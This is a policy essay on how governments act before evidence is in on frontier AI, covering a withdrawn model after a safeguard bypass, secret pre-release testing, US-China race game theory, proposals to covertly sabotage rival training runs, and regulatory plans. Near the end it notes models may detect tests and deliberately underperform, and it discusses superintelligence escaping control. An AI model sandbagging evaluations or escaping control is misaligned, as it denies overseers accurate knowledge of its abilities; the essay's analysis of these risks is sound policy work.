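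As in Iraq, acting gave officials evidence about a capability but not about what would have happened if they had not acted. They could learn in two weeks whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, but not whether anyone would have used Fable in a serious attack during the nineteen days it was unavailable.

Anthropic also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to justify action. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic said the June bypass would have scored low on the first measure. Such a standard would let officials decide before a crisis how much evidence to require, though they would still need to use judgement.

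### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos received partial clearance, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and had limited the launch at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify the threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

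OpenAI complied but said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", according to a statement quoted in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE. RANE thought the restrictions might slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, after a delay of about two weeks, which was probably too short to have helped Chinese companies much. A longer or less predictable delay could be more damaging, particularly for foreign customers who have to plan around it.

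### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it releases a product. The order disclaims any such requirement, and no law imposes one. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such a system exists anyway. He concedes that no single step created it. But the government set a standard, punished one company with export controls, asked a second company two weeks later to hold back its model, and then announced when that model could go on sale. After that, Conner argues, a request from the White House is voluntary in name only. He returned to the subject in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

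The charge comes from the right as well as from the administration's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says that its author predicted an involuntary approval system when the president signed the order, and that events had proved this correct.

Conner says the directive of 12 June starkly contradicts the order. But the order states only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and it does not limit any powers the Commerce Department has under other laws. The administration could therefore block a model without violating the order's wording. This strengthens Conner's wider argument, because the disclaimer gives developers very little protection.

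It is less clear how far OpenAI acted out of fear. The company already ran an early-access programme for defenders, and it might have agreed to a short delay even without Anthropic's example. One case of compliance is not enough to show whether it acted from goodwill or under pressure. A developer's refusal of a request, followed by release of its model, would be a better test, but none of the leading developers has an incentive to try this.

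Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries mainly about how much discretion the president has. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, so outsiders could not tell whether the June directive was motivated by security or revenge. A government that has to act on a conjecture needs people to believe it is acting in good faith, and this administration had made that difficult to believe.

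### Early action or late reaction

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal "entirely arbitrary" and objects that it came after the model was in use. The withdrawal was late, given what officials knew about the technology. Anthropic had announced the capability in April and had been working with the government on the coming order for about seven weeks when the directive arrived. Officials had good information and plenty of freedom to act, but no procedure for deciding. In that respect the case resembles the American failure to halt MIRVs more than the Rhineland.

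The postponement in May probably made no difference. Even if the president had signed the draft then, a 60-day deadline would have fallen in late July, well after Fable's release. To have a process ready by 9 June, the government would have had to start in early April at the latest, before or just as Anthropic announced Mythos. For most of 2025 it had been removing rules on AI instead. The late start is a good example of Kissinger's complaint that governments put off decisions until an event forces them to act.

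The withdrawal came early relative to the harm. A report by researchers prompted it, and the government has disclosed no attack that used the bypass. The limited release of GPT-5.6 comes closest to early action in Kissinger's sense, because it happened before the public had the model and before anyone outside had shown it was dangerous. The restriction was also brief and easy to reverse, so even a fairly weak suspicion could justify it.

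Acting late did less harm than it would have with chips, because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled, and the company could turn it off within hours. Anthropic could not have done this if it had published the weights, and an American order could not have withdrawn a Chinese model. The first premise is therefore weak for closed American models, since the government keeps much of its freedom to act after their release, but much stronger for open models.

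### What secrecy does to outside knowledge

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, but has not published it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had briefed some companies, but that other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at its contents. The few known details come from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep models in high-security environments during the 30-day review, limit which employees could use them and log every access. Officials from several agencies would jointly conduct the review. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

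Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, says the group supports rigorous testing but does not want to rely on the government's good faith. The government soon released 132 pages of records, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. When Conner wrote in October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

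Because the tests are secret, only the NSA and the participating companies will learn more about frontier models from each one. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* quotes Aya Ibrahim, a fellow there, as saying that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Outsiders also wouldn't know if the government had delayed a harmless model for no good reason. Congress and the courts can correct an early measure only if they find out that it has gone wrong.

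The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing it would show attackers which abilities American intelligence worries about most, and developers could train their models to do well on it. That case does not extend to the legal basis for the framework, the list of participating companies or the rules for choosing trusted partners, because disclosing these would not help anyone write an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some security review before release is reasonable, but warns that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. Companies are already planning their releases around the process, and each release that goes through it makes it harder for a later Congress to replace.

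## Deciding while a rival decides: the United States and China

The secrecy that prevents outsiders from judging the American testing framework also leaves Chinese officials unsure what the tests find. If an American company delays a model for a month, they cannot easily tell whether reviewers found a danger or a capability that could be used as a weapon. Their guess may influence what China builds, which will in turn influence what Americans fear.

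The earlier model assumed that a government's actions did not affect whether a threat was real. That assumption fails when two governments face the dilemma at the same time. Suppose American officials see a 30% chance that China is racing to build a decisive AI system, and they start a crash programme in case it is. This gives Chinese officials a reason to race, even if they saw none before. Once they start racing in response, the American suspicion is correct, and nobody can tell whether it was correct before the Americans acted.

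A government that holds back may persuade its rival that there is no need to hurry, but only if the rival can see that it is holding back. It may also lose a lead that it cannot recover, and it runs that risk even if it holds back in secret.

### A race that neither side wants

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start by supposing, as people who want the United States to race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad choice. A state about to fall under a rival's power has a reason to attack the rival's data centres first. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control,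 the few people running it would have enormous power over their own country.

They illustrate the choice with payoffs, in which a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each state does best to hold back if its rival does, and races only if it thinks its rival probably will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

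Let t be the probability that China holds back. Holding back then gives the United States an average of 10t, while racing gives it 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better whenever t is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could make restraint possible even if it were far from perfect.

The threshold is low because these payoffs make being left behind only one point worse than both states racing, which is hard to reconcile with the winner gaining a decisive military advantage. If the state left behind gets −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 72%. If both states also get −15 when they race, because a race might lead to war or a loss of control, the threshold falls to about 38%. A government's willingness to hold back therefore depends a good deal on how much more it fears being left behind than the race itself.

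In another of their examples, American officials think there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence they built would escape control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider equally disastrous. They go ahead because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same officials would hold back, without being any more afraid of the technology.

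Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this problem the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman think striking this balance would be easier for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would be distinct from most civilian work. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

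A more immediate difficulty is that several American companies openly say they are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and they develop it alongside the models they sell. An inspector visiting one of their data centres would struggle to tell permitted work from prohibited work.

### Agreeing early

In the last year of his life, Kissinger called for talks between the United States and China on AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) described AI as "in some ways even more terrifying" than nuclear weapons and asked whether it could erode the nuclear deterrents that had helped keep the peace. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers privately, with advice from a group of American and Chinese experts, and eventually wanted an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

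In 1963, Kissinger's example of early action was a move against Hitler. Sixty years later, he proposed that the United States act early together with its rival, China, by holding talks. Talks are a much milder measure, since either government can break them off, and both may learn something about what the other fears.

Ferguson thinks an agreement has become urgent because China is behind. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and doubts that Xi can count on the restraint that Truman showed. China might respond to its weakness by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and, with it, TSMC's chip factories. Ferguson cites Eyck Freymann's suggestion that Beijing could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist.

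He also thinks the United States can't afford an arms race. It has run down its stocks of some munitions in the war with Iran, and since 2024 it has spent more on interest payments than on defence. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s.

Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. He expects China to behave differently because it is vulnerable to American action now. But the Soviet Union was also vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan and kept working on its own bomb. A state that is behind wants its rival to stop, but it also has good reason to avoid a freeze that would keep it behind. China may therefore be more willing to accept limits on how states use AI, or on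 who else can get it, than on what China itself may build.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, focus on three dangers of racing. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, partly because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and both sides might therefore enter a crisis expecting to win. And the winner might lose control of the system it built, because racing takes time and money away from safety research.

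They give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war soon. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the same disbelief makes governments less likely to prepare for a loss of control. If one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, politicians might stop dismissing superintelligence, and might then no longer be reluctant to attack.

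Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than those that surrounded the atomic bomb, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American sources, including companies that stand to benefit from it. They may be right, but their assessment is a conjecture in Kissinger's sense, because a state racing quietly could look much the same in public.

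They recommend that the United States share what it learns about keeping AI under control, as it once shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This makes sense even if they are wrong about China, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The main difficulty is that some methods for making AI obey its owner would also make a rival's military AI more dependable, so a government would have to choose what to share.

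### Building a lead first

People who want the United States to stay ahead often accept that superintelligence would be dangerous. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a "healthy lead" would give the country "room to maneuver". With a lead of a year rather than a few weeks, it could spend some months making its systems safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might become impossible to remove.

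Anthropic took a similar position in May 2026, in a statement that Ferguson quotes. It urged policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities", and said tighter restrictions could leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Since Epoch AI put the average gap at seven months, Anthropic was asking the government to widen the American lead substantially.

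The best argument for this position is that a mistaken pause is hard to correct. If the United States pauses and then discovers that China did not, it may never regain the lost time. The United States can still offer an agreement later if it keeps its lead and China turns out to be harmless.

But the offer may be worth less by then. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety. But the Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" its aim and shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

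A growing lead may also make the leader less willing to bargain, as the American position on MIRVs suggests. Advocates of a lead could address this by stating in advance how large it must be and when talks would begin. Without such a limit, a government can always justify waiting until it is a little further ahead, and its rival has no reason to expect talks.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Kissinger's co-author Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think that deterrence can work without a clear winner or much trust. They argue that competition makes governments accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that a greater than three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Officials afraid of losing to a rival might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control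 of AI.

Their solution is for each state to expect that its rivals would disable any project that came close to giving it dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies would find out what a rival was building, and hackers or insiders could then quietly sabotage the training of its model. If that failed, a government could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the site. Protecting a data centre would be difficult, because building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

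If this worked, it would ease Kissinger's dilemma, because a government could wait for good evidence and still have time to act. In the earlier model, q would stay high until a dangerous project was nearly finished. But the government would have to recognise when a project had reached that point. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's pace, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less to go on. The government might therefore attack an ordinary commercial project on weak evidence, or wait for clear signs and act too late.

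Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI companies is easy, and that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most of them. They may be right, but a spy who reads a company's messages may still not learn what its next model will be able to do, because the company's own researchers may not know.

Covert sabotage is also a flawed threat because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which helps an attacker stay hidden. But an American company might also blame China for an ordinary failure, and Chinese officials would find it very hard to prove that they had done nothing. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is meant to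 prevent.

The proposal does include safeguards for the standoff, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to last for decades. Governments would make clear to each other how sabotage might escalate and build large data centres away from cities. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying. These measures would make the standoff safer, but they require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

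### Reassuring a rival

A government that wants to keep its lead could also try to make that lead less frightening to rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They present restraint as serving American interests, because a rival that expects the United States to destroy it may start a war first, and the United States would suffer badly in such a war even if it won.

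Such a promise is hard to believe because the United States would have changed by the time it had to keep it. It would have overwhelming power and care less about its reputation, and it might have a different president. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much either. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds its system, so it would spend just as much and break its word later. Patell and Guest see more potential in placing assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke the promise. Even then, no practical sum might outweigh the gains from dominating the world.

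The promise does not have to be completely convincing if the rival is unsure about other things. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30% chance that AI can make such dominance possible, a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it first, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined chance of disaster is 6%. If American assurances halve the last figure, the total falls to 3%, which may be low enough to make war look foolish. If China were certain of the first two points, the same assurances would still leave a 20% chance of disaster, down from 40%.

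These figures are invented, but they suggest that reassurance works best while neither government knows how powerful AI will become. Once the danger is clear, a modest promise may no longer be enough, so the two governments have good reason to start before then.

Patell and Guest suggest conducting regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. They also consider hardware that would limit what AI can do, though it may take years to develop. Verification remains difficult because China would have to know both that the American systems it could see were harmless and that the United States had no others. The assurances would probably have to cover companies too. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of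 American state power.

### What players did in 43 simulated races

Nobody has observed two governments racing towards superintelligence, so researchers have tried simulating such a race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Players typically divide into four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn covers about two years, and the teams choose their policies and research without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens.

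Government teams usually acted late, reacting to problems caused by the last generation of AI while the companies were already developing the next. Some took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. Governments that tried to negotiate at the end of a race usually ran out of time before finding terms both could accept. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team cheated. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

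The facilitators offered almost every team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it, even though many players already worried about AI risks. This counts against Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader would give up part of its lead to make AI safe. The best outcomes came when players saw the problem early, built trust over several years, and then agreed on strict verification.

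The games are much weaker evidence about how often real governments would behave this way. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains the finding that governments fall behind. Players had victory conditions to meet and faced no consequences after the last turn, which probably made cheating and reckless deployment more attractive to them than to a real government.

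The players were not typical officials, either. Many came from groups interested in AI risk, and the facilitators noticed that most were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. None of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so some of their conclusions rest on memory. The exercises cannot supply the value of t in Katzke and Futerman's model, but they can show planners ways a race might go wrong that they had not considered and let officials practise for them.

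### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI has produced few written commitments, and some of the most important claims about it come from one side's account of a private conversation.

| Meeting | What the governments published or announced | What American leaders or officials said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Both governments affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
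| September 2026, Washington | The United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents; China's account mentioned a dialogue and joint action against misuse | |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi called for cooperation on AI safety | Trump said some joint guardrails were necessary; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI |

The nuclear statement by Biden and Xi is the clearest of these commitments because both governments published it. Both probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement also includes no means of verification, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear power might still automate its launch decisions if it feared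 losing its weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", for a similar reason.

The channel announced in September 2026 could help if one government suspected the other of causing an AI failure or a cyberattack. Officials could ask before retaliating, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account said the two sides "can" continue their dialogue, which is weaker than a promise to meet on a set date. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards at the same summit, while Trump resisted curbs.

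The United States and China differed again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules but accepted that the two countries needed some guardrails. This doesn't show that China is more willing to accept limits, because a country that is behind has reason to recommend rules that slow the leader.

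The most specific claim about the Shenzhen talks came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how the agreement would work.

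Bessent's words could mean two quite different commitments. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow thousands of them as long as a person had ordered the operation. The second is probably closer to what the United States would accept, because American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons on the day Bessent gave the interview.

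## Policies for deciding before the evidence is in

Washington and Beijing may take years to agree on what human control of military AI means, but much of what a government can do about Kissinger's dilemma doesn't require agreement with a rival. A government can arrange to learn sooner, keep the ability to act for longer, or make its early measures easier to correct.

| Aim | Typical measures | Main weakness |
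|---|---|---|
| Learn sooner | Reporting duties, model testing, whistleblower protection | The government may not act on what it learns |
| Keep the ability to act for longer | Trained staff, secure AI laboratories, defences that can absorb an attack | A government with more time may use it to put off the decision |
| Make early action easier to correct | Expiry dates, review clauses, replaceable technical standards | A good rule may lapse along with the bad ones |

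### Radical Optionality

The most detailed plan is *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend the time preparing to regulate it well. They assume that AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them. They also assume that governments will have to oversee AI because its military uses are so large, and that building the institutions to do so will take years.

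The plan depends most on the last assumption. If a government could hire and equip a competent regulator in a month, it could wait for the evidence. Winter and Bullock think a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. This is Kissinger's third premise applied to institutions, although they do not cite him.

Winter and Bullock argue first against leaving AI to the market. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known defender of "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and deal with new harms as they appear. He has long argued that a government that bases its policy on the worst cases will prevent the best ones. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, and think overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of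 deaths from the smoke of other fuels. But nobody wants to leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and they suspect that people who would leave AI to the market assume AI will stay fairly modest. If AI became as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments would step in anyway, and an unprepared government might do so clumsily.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model two months later gives this prediction some support, since officials had no procedure ready and used export law instead. Thierer's supporters could argue instead that officials used a broad power on doubtful evidence and would misuse new powers too. The risk of misuse depends largely on which powers officials get. A duty to report test results does not let an official withdraw a model, although the results may prompt the official to try.

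Winter and Bullock also reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid a technology until its developers proved it safe. Every important technology carries some risk, so the rule would block advanced AI for the foreseeable future. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. These arguments work better against a general ban than against a narrow one, because a government that stopped models from helping people make pathogens would give up very little of the benefit Winter and Bullock describe.

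They object to detailed rules written in advance because governments forecast technology badly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Governments also find it hard to change course once they have committed to a way of regulating.

### The powers it would build

Winter and Bullock propose starting with information from developers, who would report sensitive test results to a federal agency and publish whatever they could without harming their business. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it.

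Employees could warn the government about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, but California's SB 53 protects only some of them, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported a plan to do so might have had little protection.

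The rest of the programme is mostly administrative. Congress would give the federal testing centre a basis in law and fund it properly. The government would set security standards for AI laboratories, make compliance a condition of federal contracts, and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. Companies could share safety information without fear of antitrust cases. Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

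Winter and Bullock's plan is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They write that governments should accept almost any expense, including political capital, and that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worthwhile when the stakes are so high. Political capital is an odd thing to treat as nearly unlimited. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill on whistleblowers may well take the place of a bill on testing.

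The plan is vaguest about when a government should start to regulate. Winter and Bullock say it should do so if it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed to address an intolerable risk to public safety or national security. They don't give a test or numerical threshold, or say which official would decide. Kissinger complained that such dangers become clear too late. In a shorter version for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) admits that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough. A reader commented below the article that deciding when to use the capacity to act is separate from building it, and harder.

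A government could therefore use the plan as an excuse for delay, pointing to its new testing centre when asked what it was doing about AI. Winter and Bullock reply that the preparations have to begin now, and that people who want stricter rules should support them in the meantime. That answers the charge that they would do nothing, but a well-informed government can still hesitate, as the Nixon administration did over MIRVs. A fixed decision date would help, as it would have with MIRVs, particularly if a named official had to publish the reasons for the decision.

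Winter and Bullock also discuss the danger that governments will abuse their new powers. They deliberately do not propose expanding emergency powers, even though a government would need them most in a fast-moving catastrophe. They think the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials can turn powers meant for wartime or foreign adversaries on an American company. They would also require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

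They rely on Congress and the White House to oversee the powers they do propose. White House oversight is little protection if the abuse starts there. Another of Bullock's readers pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will, and that this makes it harder to build an expert staff. Courts, published rules and reports to Congress would be better safeguards, because a president cannot easily stop them.

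### Rules for systems nobody understands

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht gives a different reason for waiting. He thinks most specific policies written for superintelligence now will miss the point, because nobody knows what the systems will be like, what risks they will bring, or what condition governments will be in when they arrive. He still accepts that states can shape the development of superintelligence, and that they could do it very badly.

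Leicht expects a gap, probably of years, between AI that can do most human work and AI that far exceeds people. He argues that voters will care enough to support large measures, and experts will see enough to design them, only during that gap. That period may also be a terrible time to make policy. Many office workers could have lost their jobs, countries without advanced AI might feel cornered, and legislators might no longer understand what they were regulating. Leicht would work on those problems first, by preparing for job losses, spreading access to AI more widely and getting people who understand it into government.

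Leicht says that his argument does not suit people who expect AI to improve itself very rapidly. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the gap he is counting on could be shorter than he thought, though the finding does not show that it will be. His objection is persuasive against detailed rules for what a superintelligence may do, which would rest almost entirely on guesswork, but less so if it extends to reporting duties, which need no forecast. Leicht also warns that a shock may come too late for states to build the capacity to respond, so in practice he wants many of the same things as Winter and Bullock.

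### Assuming the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders should plan for the most difficult version of a trend that is already visible, whether or not they expect that version to occur. They draw this rule from the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces could take. Because nobody can know how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want leaders to weigh the trade-offs in advance and find practical steps to take now.

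This rule is sensible for planning, which takes up most of officials' time, but as a rule for action it would be as dangerous as the Munich analogy, which can make almost any early measure look worthwhile. Chorev and Predd seem to mean it for planning, since they also call for humility and caution in judging rival strategies.

The rule also doesn't specify which worst case to assume. The United States should hurry if the worst outcome is China building a decisive system first, but slow down if it is an American company losing control of its own system. Planning for one outcome may make the other more likely, so someone still has to judge how likely each is.

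Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman propose instead that policymakers choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous scenarios, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university. This is easier to budget for, but it works badly if everyone's base case is wrong in the same direction, as the CIA's was in 1948 about the Soviet bomb. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is closer to Chorev and Predd's approach and urges governments to assess and address the most challenging scenarios immediately.

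Officials can also rehearse for a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants face a sudden national security crisis that is also a sign of a deeper change in AI. A person playing the national security adviser leads them through what the crisis means. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of RAND's research is that governments must develop their tools and plans long before the crisis. RAND is also looking for "no regret" investments, which would be worth making even if the danger never appeared.

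### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

In April 2026 two RAND researchers proposed a strategy that does not depend on winning or slowing the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say an all-out race is dangerous partly because governments expect the first state to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

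Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A state with missiles hidden in submarines could survive a first strike and still retaliate, so its leaders did not have to launch on the first ambiguous warning. For AI, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, even as those weapons change quickly. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and American leaders would have more options later.

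In the earlier model, this reduces L, the loss a country suffers if it fails to stop a threat in time. If L falls from 1,000 to 200, the probability at which the government should act at once rises from about 0.08 to 0.21. The government can wait for better evidence because being wrong would do less damage.

It is harder to tell whether such defences would work. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would do to a power grid or an air force, whereas engineers knew roughly what a nuclear warhead would do to a silo. If the first state to build a superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, other states might have no way to withstand an attack. Chinese officials may also struggle to tell an American programme to counter AI weapons from a programme to build them. Better protection for data centres and electricity supplies is easier to justify, since it would also help against ordinary hackers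 and threatens nobody.

AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* suggests another way to keep options open. Governments would keep competing for now while preparing detailed plans to switch to cooperation late in the race. Such plans would help, but relying on a late switch is risky, because governments that began negotiating near the end of the simulated AI races usually ran out of time.

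### Commitments that take effect when a capability appears

Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event happens. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will add certain safeguards before releasing it. The main advantage is that people agree on what counts as evidence before they know whom it will inconvenience, so they cannot keep asking for more proof as the danger approaches.

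Anthropic used a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's policy required tighter security and stronger filters for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule it out.

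That choice determined which kind of mistake the company was more likely to make. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic spent money on security it did not need and its filters blocked some innocent questions. If the company had waited for proof and its tests had missed the ability, the public would have been using a dangerous model without the safeguards, perhaps for months. Tests are more likely to miss an ability if a model can detect them and deliberately underperform, so an unclear result should be treated as positive when the safeguards are cheap.

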